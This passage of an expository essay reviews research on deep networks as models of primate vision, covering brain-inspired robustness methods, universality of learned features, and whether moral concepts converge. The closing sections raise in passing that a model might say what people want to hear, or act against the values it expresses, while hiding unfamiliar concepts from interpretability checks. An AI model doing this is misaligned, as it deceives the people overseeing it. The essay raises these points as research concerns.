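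Other commentators accepted much of the criticism but disagreed about the remedy. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, proposed keeping deep learning but training networks on tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argued that as networks grew larger, their strategies were becoming less like those of humans, and that they needed different training. The response to the commentaries, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), states that everyone agrees that deep networks will have an important role in modelling human vision. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how to evaluate them and how much a good prediction explains.

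Controlled experiments also need scrutiny. The cue-conflict images were meant to set texture against shape, but the cues also differed in how much of the picture they covered and how easily people could recognise each one. Further experiments separated these effects. The original experiment still had an advantage over a single prediction score, because it produced a specific claim about which cues networks use that others could test and correct.

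In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replied to Bowers and colleagues that deep networks are a way of expressing many hypotheses. The ResNet-50 results support this, since the same design had a shape bias of 22% or 81% depending on its training images. But if researchers can retrain a network until it passes a test, passing means little unless the network also does better on tests that did not guide its training. Training on repainted photographs brought ResNet-50 close to people on cue-conflict images, but it barely improved its recognition of visual anagrams and did not make its metamers easier for people to recognise.

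## Putting brain structure and brain data into networks

Some researchers have tried to narrow the gap between networks and people by copying the brain's design or training networks on brain recordings. They usually aim for robustness, meaning that the network still gives the right answer when an image is degraded or slightly altered. To show that the brain data made the difference, the network should outperform both an ordinary network and one trained the same way but with scrambled data or a simple rule in place of the brain data.

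### Borrowed designs

Convolutional networks borrowed from the brain in the loosest way, which was also the most influential. Engineers took only an outline from Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, by way of the Neocognitron. They used no brain recordings and did not change the training objective.

Vision transformers, which draw little on vision science, have since succeeded, showing that even this outline is not essential. CORnet-S's brain-like loops did help, however, when training data were scarce.

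### A fixed model of V1

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues borrowed from the brain much more precisely in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They first compared 30 networks and found that those that better predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V1 were also harder to fool with adversarial images. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three networks trained to resist such attacks. They therefore built VOneNets, in which a fixed model of V1 replaces the first block of an ordinary network.

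The V1 model has three steps:

1. It applies 512 Gabor filters to the image. A program draws their orientations, stripe widths and sizes at random from the distributions that earlier experiments had measured in primate V1.
2. Half of the channels then apply a rectifier, like simple cells, and the other half use the energy model of complex cells.
3. Every unit receives random noise with a variance equal to its activity, because the spike counts of real neurons vary by roughly that much.

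The researchers scaled the average response to 0.324, the number of spikes a V1 neuron produces on average in 25 milliseconds. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the average response.

A trained layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network takes as input. Training on ImageNet then uses the usual objective but leaves the V1 model unchanged. The researchers compared the result with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with two versions trained for robustness. One was trained on adversarial images (adversarial training), and the other on repainted photographs and images with noise chosen to be difficult.

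| Network | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Difficult noise and repainted photographs | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| ResNet-50 with the V1 model | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

The corrupted images had 15 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and simulated weather. Averaged over attacks and corruptions, the network with the V1 model had the highest accuracy, at 45.6%, compared with 42.3% for adversarial training. But each of the other defences was better at the problem it was designed for. Nearly all of the V1 model's benefit came from resisting attacks, and it raised accuracy on corrupted images by only about one percentage point. Its main advantage over adversarial training was that it reduced accuracy on clean images much less and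 added no training time.

Dapello and colleagues then removed parts of the V1 model to see which ones mattered. Without the noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, almost to the level of the ordinary network, while accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose slightly. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half the gain of the full V1 model. The filters without noise contributed only about 3 of the 18 points gained on average over attacks and corruptions, so the filters and noise evidently work much better together.

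Noise can make a defence look stronger than it is, because attackers follow gradients, which noise makes unreliable. To allow for this, the researchers averaged ten gradient estimates at every step of the attack. They also switched the noise off after training, for both the attack and the test. More than half of the improvement remained, so the noise must have changed what the later layers learned.

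The versions of the network with and without noise predicted V1 neurons about equally well but differed greatly in robustness, which counts against the idea that the network is robust because it resembles V1. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between robustness and similarity to V1 is far from resolved.

It is also uncertain how much the measured filter properties matter. In the original experiments, drawing these properties uniformly from the same range hardly changed the results. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) repeated the comparison with a smaller network, smaller images and no noise. Filters with the measured properties raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7.85% relative to an ordinary network, which has no V1 model. Uniformly drawn filters did 8.72% worse than the measured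 ones, which implies that they did slightly worse than the ordinary network.

In that study, the brain measurements were needed. The uniform set contained many small filters for very fine patterns, whose strong responses dominated the input to the later layers. The measured set contained few of these filters. Barbulescu and colleagues argue that the measured set does not simply blur the image, since both sets include similar numbers of high-frequency filters. But the most influential filters in the better network preferred somewhat coarser patterns, so a difference in frequency could still explain part of the gain.

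*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the V1 model by adding a model of the processing that occurs before signals reach the cortex.

### Mouse recordings as a training signal

VOneNets use published statistics about neurons. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) instead used recordings to train a network to classify images and match the geometry of responses in mouse V1 at the same time. The researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at once. Most photographs appeared only once, so the responses were very noisy. They therefore trained a digital twin on the recordings and used its predictions in place of the raw responses.

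For each pair of photographs i and j, they computed the similarity of the predicted activity patterns, S_brain, on a scale from −1 to 1. They computed S_net in the same way from the artificial network. Training then minimised

L = L_task + α × [arctanh(S_net) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

L_task is the usual classification error, and α sets the weight given to matching the brain. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so errors there add more to the loss. If S_brain is 0.5, the squared difference after this transform is 0.85 when S_net is 0.9 and 0.20 when S_net is 0.1, although both values are 0.4 away from the target.

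Training alternated between labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, and pairs of photographs the mice had seen. S_net was a weighted average over five layers. Training also adjusted these weights, so the researchers did not decide in advance which layer should resemble V1. Usually, a single layer ended up with nearly all the weight.

They chose similarities over an encoding model because a network could learn to predict the neurons through a suitable regression even if its own geometry stayed very different from the brain's.

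The network trained with mouse data classified about 50% of the noisiest images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. Larger changes to an image were also needed to make it misclassify the image. The table shows the typical size of the smallest change that caused an error, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Similarities used in training | Smallest successful change |
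|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 |
| From a layer of VGG, another artificial network | 0.0028 |
| From the mice, shuffled | 0.0030 |
| From the mice | 0.0034 |

The mouse data gave the largest gain, but the shuffled version gave more than half as much. Shuffling destroys the information about which photographs evoked similar responses in the mice's neurons, so much of the benefit came from having any second objective of this kind. The improvement was also small in absolute terms. A network with adversarial training withstood changes of 0.029, more than eight times as large, although such networks did worse against kinds of attack they had not been trained on.

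Using the raw recordings instead of the twin's predictions did not give the same protection against noise. Li and colleagues attributed this to the variability of the responses. However, the twin is a small convolutional network, so its biases could have influenced the target. Li and colleagues said the most important open question was which aspect of the neural representation was responsible for the gains.

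### Low spatial frequencies

In 2023, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues suggested in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that the mouse data had taught the network to rely on coarse patterns. Random noise and the adversarial changes that fool ordinary networks both consist mostly of fine patterns, so a network that relies less on fine detail should resist both.

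They tested this with hybrid images, which combine the coarse patterns of one photograph with the fine patterns of another. When the frequency dividing coarse from fine is very low, the hybrid contains nearly all of the second photograph, and a network identifies that one. As the researchers raised the dividing frequency, the network eventually switched to the first. The ordinary network switched at 0.53, on a scale where 1 is the frequency of the finest pattern the image can hold. The network trained with mouse data switched at 0.37, so it needed much less of the first photograph's detail to recognise it.

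Mice have poor eyesight, which would explain the preference for coarse patterns. Their V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 stripes per degree of the visual field, compared with 2.43 in monkeys. At the size each species saw the photographs, this is roughly 3 stripes across an image for mice and 16 for monkeys. A network trained to predict monkey V1 also became more robust, but it shifted less towards coarse patterns. The researchers suspect that monkey V1 offers other useful features.

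If a preference for coarse patterns is enough to make a network robust, brain recordings should be unnecessary. The researchers put a fixed layer that slightly blurred every image in front of an ordinary network, then trained the network as usual. On CIFAR-10, it was about as robust as several networks designed for robustness. But the comparison used colour images and left out the network trained with mouse data, which had learned from greyscale images. On the larger images of ImageNet, blurring explained less of the difference between robust and ordinary networks, and too much blurring lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

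Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, made the missing comparison. They noticed that the twin's similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with a much simpler quantity, the similarity of the photographs' pixels. They kept the formula for the loss and replaced S_brain with a rule:

- 1 if the pixel similarity is above 0.8
- −1 if it is below −0.8
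- 0 otherwise

In practice they used values slightly below 1 and slightly above −1, where arctanh is finite. The rule trains the network to represent near-copies of an image similarly and most other pairs of images as unrelated. It may help against small alterations because near-copies are much like slightly altered versions of one image.

Networks trained with this rule were about as robust as those trained with mouse data to random noise and two kinds of attack, and both methods failed against a third kind. Using the pixel similarities without the thresholds helped less, so the rule does more than copy what the mouse data and the pixels have in common. In all the attacks, the attacker could not see inside the network, and stronger attacks might reveal a difference between the two methods. On the available evidence, the mouse recordings were not needed for the gain in robustness, but they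 helped in finding it, since Attias and colleagues started from the earlier result with mice.

Other work on V1 supports the same conclusion. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes a study by Federer and others in which training with monkey V1 data improved a network's accuracy and its tolerance of wrong labels. Random data with similar statistics gave comparable improvements.

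The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a method by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that gives a classifier several versions of each picture at different resolutions and requires its answer to stay consistent across them. The essay reports that the classifier became much more robust and that attacks on it changed images in ways that make sense to people. For example, to turn an elephant into a dinosaur, an attack coloured it green and added spikes.

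This method takes inspiration from the eye but uses no brain data. If its results hold, a change to the input can make a network's categories more like a person's. The results hold only if the attacks were strong enough, because a complicated defence can hide the gradients that an attack follows, as a noisy one can. A control network that receives a single blurred copy of the input would show whether the benefit comes from having several resolutions or just from losing fine detail.

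### Recordings from later visual areas

Pixel similarities are a good substitute for recordings from mouse V1 because V1 responds to simple local patterns. They should be a poor substitute for recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT), where very different pictures of the same kind of object can produce similar activity. Recordings from later areas are therefore a better test of whether a network can learn something from brain data that it could not learn from a simple rule.

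In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained the later layers of CORnet-S to match recordings from monkey IT, using CKA to measure similarity. According to Jain and colleagues, the network then matched IT better even for animals and images that it had not been trained on. It also became more robust to attack and behaved more like people on several tests. The result for new animals means that the network had learned something common to monkeys, not just the peculiarities of the recorded neurons.

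Jain and colleagues extended the method to three areas at once. They trained CORnet-Z, a small network with a layer for each visual area, to minimise

L = L_task + λ₁L_V1 + λ₂L_V4 + λ₃L_IT

Each of the last three terms measures the mismatch between one layer and recordings from the corresponding area of macaque cortex, and each λ sets how much that area counts. The recordings came from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT. The researchers tried three ways of measuring the mismatch. They trained every version ten times, using the same ten sets of starting weights they used for a network trained without brain data.

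They tested the networks on 19 kinds of image corruption. With a correlation-based method, which earlier studies had favoured, matching all three areas improved performance on none of them, and matching IT alone improved performance on two. The best of the other methods, VICReg, makes the network's and the brain's patterns for the same image more similar while keeping the units within each from becoming redundant. It improved performance on four kinds when applied to all three areas.

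Randomising the brain data strongly affected the correlation method, mildly affected VICReg and had no effect on the third method, InfoNCE. InfoNCE had improved performance on two kinds of corruption, so those gains evidently did not depend on which image had produced which response. The overall results are modest. The network was also weak from the start, classifying only about 45% of undamaged images correctly, and a stronger network might respond differently.

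Recordings from people give the clearest evidence that brain data itself can make networks more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to match activity in seven areas of the human ventral stream. Networks matched to later areas resisted adversarial attacks better than those matched to V1. Networks matched to any of the seven areas did better than an ordinary network, networks trained to match random signals, and networks trained on shuffled responses from an early or a late area.

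Shao and colleagues asked whether spatial frequency could explain these gains too, and their initial analysis suggested that it could. They inferred which frequencies each network relied on from the frequencies that attacks on it had exploited. The more robust networks relied more on very coarse patterns, with fewer than 3.5 stripes across the image, and on a middle band of 28 to 56 stripes that people need to recognise objects. Across the networks, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with reliance on the coarse patterns and 0.98 with reliance on the middle band.

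They then trained new networks to rely more on these frequencies, without using brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of all patterns outside a chosen band, so that only the patterns inside it still formed recognisable shapes. The networks did come to rely more on the chosen band. But relying more on the middle band made them less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98. Relying more on coarse patterns improved robustness only modestly, even though this training shifted the networks' reliance on frequency much further than brain data had. The new networks were also hardly any closer to the geometry of human brain activity.

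So a preference for coarse patterns is not enough to explain what networks gain from later areas of the human brain. This need not conflict with the results from mice, whose V1 mostly carries coarse patterns. It is still unclear what the human recordings supply, but it may be information about which objects belong together, in more detail than category labels give. Another artificial network could supply similar information, but none of the four controls tested this. Li's group used VGG as such a control in 2019. Repeating that control with a late layer of a modern network would show whether the information has to come from a brain.

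### Robust networks without brain data

Training networks to be robust can also make them more brain-like, at least for V1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarial training, which uses no brain recordings, improved predictions of V1 neurons. It also moved the networks' preferences for coarse and fine patterns closer to those of the neurons. In the VOneNet study, the hand-built V1 model predicted V1 no better than a typical network with adversarial training. Engineers can therefore get V1-like features from either neuroscience or adversarial training.

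The same does not hold further along the ventral stream. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT and found that the training had not improved similarity, though it had made the networks less like ordinary ones. Dapello and colleagues found in 2022 that matching IT can make a network more robust, but the reverse is evidently not true.

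## What brains can and cannot tell us about networks

Engineers who train networks on brain recordings hope to add something ordinary training misses. But if universality is right, ordinary training already produces many of the brain's features. What we can learn about networks from brains therefore depends on which features the two share and what follows from sharing them.

### The inference and its premises

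The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Brains and networks learn from similar data and face similar demands.
2. Systems that learn from similar data under similar demands form similar features.
3. Brains and networks therefore have similar features, so finding a feature in one is evidence that the other has it.

Researchers can reason from brains to networks or from networks to brains. Ding and colleagues' mouse cells are an example of the second, because they resemble detectors already known from InceptionV1. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) wants neuroscientists to investigate more often whether principles behind generative AI also operate in the brain.

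Networks and brains have only partly similar data and demands. A network usually starts from random weights, whereas a brain starts with evolved structure. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that visual cortex has edge detectors before any task-specific learning begins. Evolution and early development thus produce some of the features that a network learns by training on photographs. This strengthens the case that edge detectors are useful, since two very different processes lead to them, but it also means that a brain isn't a second run of the same training.

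The claim that similar data produce similar features is well supported for edges but much less well supported for later stages, where most neurons have no close counterpart even in a second network of the same design. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin raised a separate, logical problem in 2023. A model that works as the brain does should predict brain activity, but other mechanisms could give the same predictions, so accurate predictions don't prove that a model works as the brain does.

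Their objection rules out proof, but a good prediction can still be evidence of shared features. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to share the brain's features or to have different ones, and that a network with shared features would pass a prediction test 90% of the time. A pass raises the probability of shared features from 50% to only 60% if networks with different features would pass 60% of the time, but to 90% if they would pass 10% of the time.

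Tests on ordinary photographs are often closer to the 60% case. A network with the wrong features has a harder time passing experiments that show optimised images to the animal. Most of the evidence is still correlational, so beyond early vision it supports the conclusion only weakly.

### What shared features leave open

A feature found in a brain can be computed from sensory input and is probably useful for something, so it is reasonable to guess that a network with similar input will learn it too. In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, compares brains and AI systems to birds and aeroplanes, which both have to deal with lift and friction. An engineer could learn something about air from a wing shape that birds and aeroplanes share, but not how a bird's wing grows or where the bird is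 going.

We can infer little from shared features about how either system learned them. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, notes that the precise rule by which synapses change remains unknown. Sparse coding and training on labelled photographs both produce edge filters, so the filters don't reveal which procedure produced them. Brains also learn at several speeds. According to Zador and colleagues, the hippocampus can store an episode after one or a few exposures, the neocortex slowly extracts regularities from many episodes, and replay during sleep gradually transfers memories from one to the other. Most deployed AI systems do not learn from experience after training ends. A network could therefore have the same face features as a person and still be unable to remember a new face it has just processed.

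Similar representations do not imply similar goals either. A deer and a wolf may recognise a wolf by much the same visual features, but only the deer runs away. To predict what a network will do with a feature, a researcher needs to know what the network's training rewarded and how its later layers use the feature.

Shared features also don't imply similar efficiency, because very different hardware can compute the same thing. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours and that the brain runs on roughly 20 watts. At that power, a brain would use about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, so training the model takes about 14,000 times as much energy. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the energy that went into evolving the brain and the fact that one trained model can serve millions of people.

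Using a network's match with the brain to predict its behaviour in new situations requires assuming that the match holds beyond the images or sentences used to test it. Adversarial images and metamers show that it often doesn't, but such a difference is not necessarily a fault in the network. Feather and colleagues say that the brain is a natural reference point because it is the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts, but that it is not necessarily the upper limit.

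### Why copying shared features may be redundant

The better the evidence for universality, the weaker the case for copying the brain's features into a network. If training finds a feature anyway, building it in saves little. A simple estimate of the benefit is

expected gain = (1 − p) × q × v

Here p is the probability that ordinary training finds the feature, q is the probability that the feature would help the network, and v is the size of the improvement if it does. A feature that nearly every learner finds might have p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, for an expected gain of 0.045v. A feature so far seen only in brains might have p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, for an expected gain of 0.18v, which is four times as large even though the feature is much less likely to be useful.

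These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why brains may be most instructive where networks still differ from them. The risk is that a feature found only in brains may meet a need that networks don't have. Mouse cortex's preference for coarse patterns probably reflects poor eyesight. It happened to help networks too, but nobody could have assumed it would.

The history of computer vision supports the redundancy argument. Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that early programs searched images for edges using hand-designed methods, all of which researchers later discarded. Trained networks then learned edge filters by themselves. The designers were right that edges matter, but they did not need to build edge detection in.

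The argument is weaker when training data are scarce, as with CORnet-S's brain-like loops, because p is then lower. Structure borrowed from brains could be more useful in robotics than for photographs or text, because every training example may require a machine to move through the physical world.

### Neuroscience-inspired AI and the "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search combined with learning by self-play brought similar success in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems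 that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton thinks built-in knowledge helps at first but then holds progress back. In his view, the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, so designers should build in only the methods for discovering them. He identifies search and learning as the methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows.

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) read the same history differently in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They credit studies of brains and animals with inspiring convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, and call for large investments in "NeuroAI", research that joins neuroscience and AI. As a goal, they propose an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to behave indistinguishably from a living one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to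 build a dam.

The argument for trying to match animals first is that perception and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought for perhaps 100,000. Its proponents infer that matching an animal is most of the work, and that human-level intelligence would then be a much smaller step. Language models have since become good at language and mathematics before robots became good at handling objects. This fits the idea that dexterity is harder, but it weakens the case for starting there.

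Sutton and Zador disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sutton himself writes that modern vision networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and convolution derives from Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats. He objects to building what people have discovered into AI systems, whereas most of Zador's proposals concern how a brain learns and computes. They mainly disagree about whether neuroscience can still supply general methods that keep improving with more computing power. A better learning rule might be such a method, but a fixed set of edge filters would not.

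Historical examples can't settle this, because each side picks the ones that support it. Even the 2022 paper advocating NeuroAI says that attention in networks was only "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain, and that AI researchers often rely on neuroscience that is decades old.

The newer statement by Zador and colleagues came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. They accept that scaling may well continue to produce gains, but think scale alone is unlikely to close three gaps: interaction with the physical world, continual learning, and efficiency in energy and data. As an example of the first, they say no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

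The list of weaknesses has changed since 2022, partly in Sutton's favour. The earlier paper said that language models struggled with basic causal reasoning and physical common sense. The new one calls them impressively robust within language and looks for failures mainly outside it. The gap in energy use has widened. The earlier paper put the energy used to train GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, about a fiftieth of the 2026 figure, although newer models can also do far more.

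Sutton has also become a critic of language models. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he thinks they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They want a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, the same power as a human brain. Sutton therefore shares Zador's concerns about continual learning and energy. He expects the solution to come from learning algorithms, including one that he and Javed call continual backprop. The interview describes what they hope to achieve, not a working system of that size.

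Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, disagrees with both. In an October 2025 interview, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, he says he hesitates to take inspiration from brains because a very different process produced them. Today's models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet, so he compares them to ghosts rather than animals, though he would like to make them somewhat more animal-like. According to Zvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he replies to Sutton that animals do not learn everything from their own experience, because evolution has already prepared them.

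Zador's group agrees about evolution but concludes that engineers should borrow what it produced. They propose replacing random starting weights with structures grown from a compact set of rules, much as a genome guides the growth of a brain. They list this as a five-to-ten-year goal. Karpathy's caution seems reasonable until someone shows that such a start still helps a large, well-trained network.

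### Carrying interpretability from one model to the next

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network, partly to detect dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. The work is slow, and companies release new models every few months. Olah and colleagues compare the problem to biology, where it would make little sense to study cells in general if every species had its own organelles and proteins. If universality were true in its strongest form, researchers could build a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

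Even when an old and a new model share a feature, a researcher has to find where it is represented in the new one. One way would be to run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map from the old model's activity to the new model's. The map converts the feature's direction in the old model into a candidate direction in the new one. The researcher then has to change the new model's activity along that direction and check that the output changes as expected, because the direction may represent something merely correlated with the feature.

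Circuits may transfer less well than features. In an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad describes a study of networks trained on problems from representation theory, a branch of algebra. The networks used the same general algorithm but differed in how they carried it out. A researcher who had studied one network would know which algorithm to look for in the next, but would still have to work out how that network implemented it.

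Shared features may also be the easiest to understand. In Mahner and colleagues' comparison of vision models, the least universal dimensions were the hardest for people to interpret. A catalogue of shared features could therefore omit much of what is peculiar to a model. This matters for safety because a model's unexpected behaviour may depend on those peculiarities.

### Natural and convergent abstractions

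Checking whether a model is telling the truth or trying to avoid harm requires first finding the concepts of truth and harm in it. This would be easier if most learners arrived at the same concepts as people. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the world allows short summaries that preserve nearly everything relevant at a distance, and that most learners find these summaries.

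The standard example is a gas. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their exact positions soon stop mattering to anything across the room. The temperature still matters, so any system that has to predict the air's effects has a reason to represent temperature.

Wentworth and David Lorell later made this more precise. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant regions of a sealed box of gas. A summary Λ of them is natural if it meets two conditions:

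- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once the temperature is known, measuring the molecules in one region provides almost no further information about those in the other.

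Suppose a person uses the summary Λ, a network uses Λ′, and both summaries meet the conditions. We can then work out Λ′ from either part of the world, X₁ or X₂. If Λ′ could still vary when Λ was fixed, learning X₁ would give us Λ′ and therefore something new about X₂. But Λ mediates between the two parts, so once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Λ therefore determines Λ′, and by the same reasoning Λ′ determines Λ. The person's concept and the network's concept can then be translated into each other.

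This result assumes that the person and the network assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. It also applies only to concepts that have a natural summary. Temperature is a good candidate, but it is much less clear that "honesty" is. Even when a natural summary exists, the result does not show that training will lead a network to use it.

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a weaker proposal from 2026, holds that different systems form similar concepts when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies for swimming fast. The similarity can also depend on other traits the systems happen to share. For example, sharks and dolphins both have a spine, while squid also hunt in the sea but have no spine and look quite different.

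The two hypotheses overlap, since the physics of water is one reason fast swimmers look alike, but they differ on what happens when a learner's design or training changes. A capable learner should keep a concept that is natural in Wentworth's sense, while a concept that is only convergent could change. Image classifiers seem to fit the weaker, convergent hypothesis, because their agreement with people breaks down on adversarial images and appears to depend on design details such as the use of several resolutions.

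### Whether moral concepts converge

Some people think the behavior of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, suggests that models can learn a general concept of goodness through training. If that concept is natural, it should remain reliable as models become more powerful. If it is only convergent, a model's idea of goodness could match people's in everyday cases but fail when the model uses it to choose among unusual actions.

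Suppose a model scores possible actions for goodness, with most scores between −3 and 3, and its scores match people's judgments except for one action in 1,000, which it wrongly scores 10. A researcher who checks 100 random actions has about a 90% chance of finding no mistake. But if the model searches 10,000 actions for the one with the highest score, it will almost certainly choose a mistake. Searching more actions makes this even more likely, although the model's concept of goodness has not changed.

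Human moral instincts probably evolved in primates that lived in large groups and cooperated with others outside their close family. Intelligent social insects might have very different ideas of fairness, so such concepts may not be natural in Wentworth's sense. There is still reason to expect at least some convergence, because language models may pick up the human version simply by learning from human writing, which is full of moral judgments.

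Ali Minai, an engineer who contributed a statement to Fellous and colleagues' report, is less optimistic. He argues that systems structured by learning alone could be more "alien" than ones whose design draws on biology, and could have faults that are hard to detect. He wants developers to build in cooperative drives, as breeders have done with dogs. In the same report, Anthony Zador suggests that cooperation in social animals could inspire ways to align AI with human interests. If networks and brains converged strongly on moral concepts, Minai would have less reason to worry about alien concepts, but a model might still lack cooperative drives.

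### Knowing a concept and acting on it

A system can have a concept of something, and so recognise it, without caring about it. People can understand both selfishness and generosity, whichever guides their own behaviour. A model that represents cruelty accurately could likewise use that information to avoid it, to write a convincing villain, or to hurt someone. Zador and colleagues note that language models can produce words of concern, but their later actions do not always reflect the values expressed. Bringing a model's concepts closer to human ones would not by itself make its actions match those values.

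A network can also have human-like concepts alongside others that people lack. The human-like ones may even give researchers false confidence, since a model needs a good representation of people to predict what they want to hear. A researcher who looked only for familiar concepts might find them all and miss the ones that determine what the model does.

Locating a concept is still useful because researchers can then manipulate it, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant" in Claude. They could also strengthen or suppress a model's representation of harm while it chooses between actions. If the model's descriptions of harm changed but its choices did not, it would have the concept but not use it to choose between actions, at least in the situations tested.
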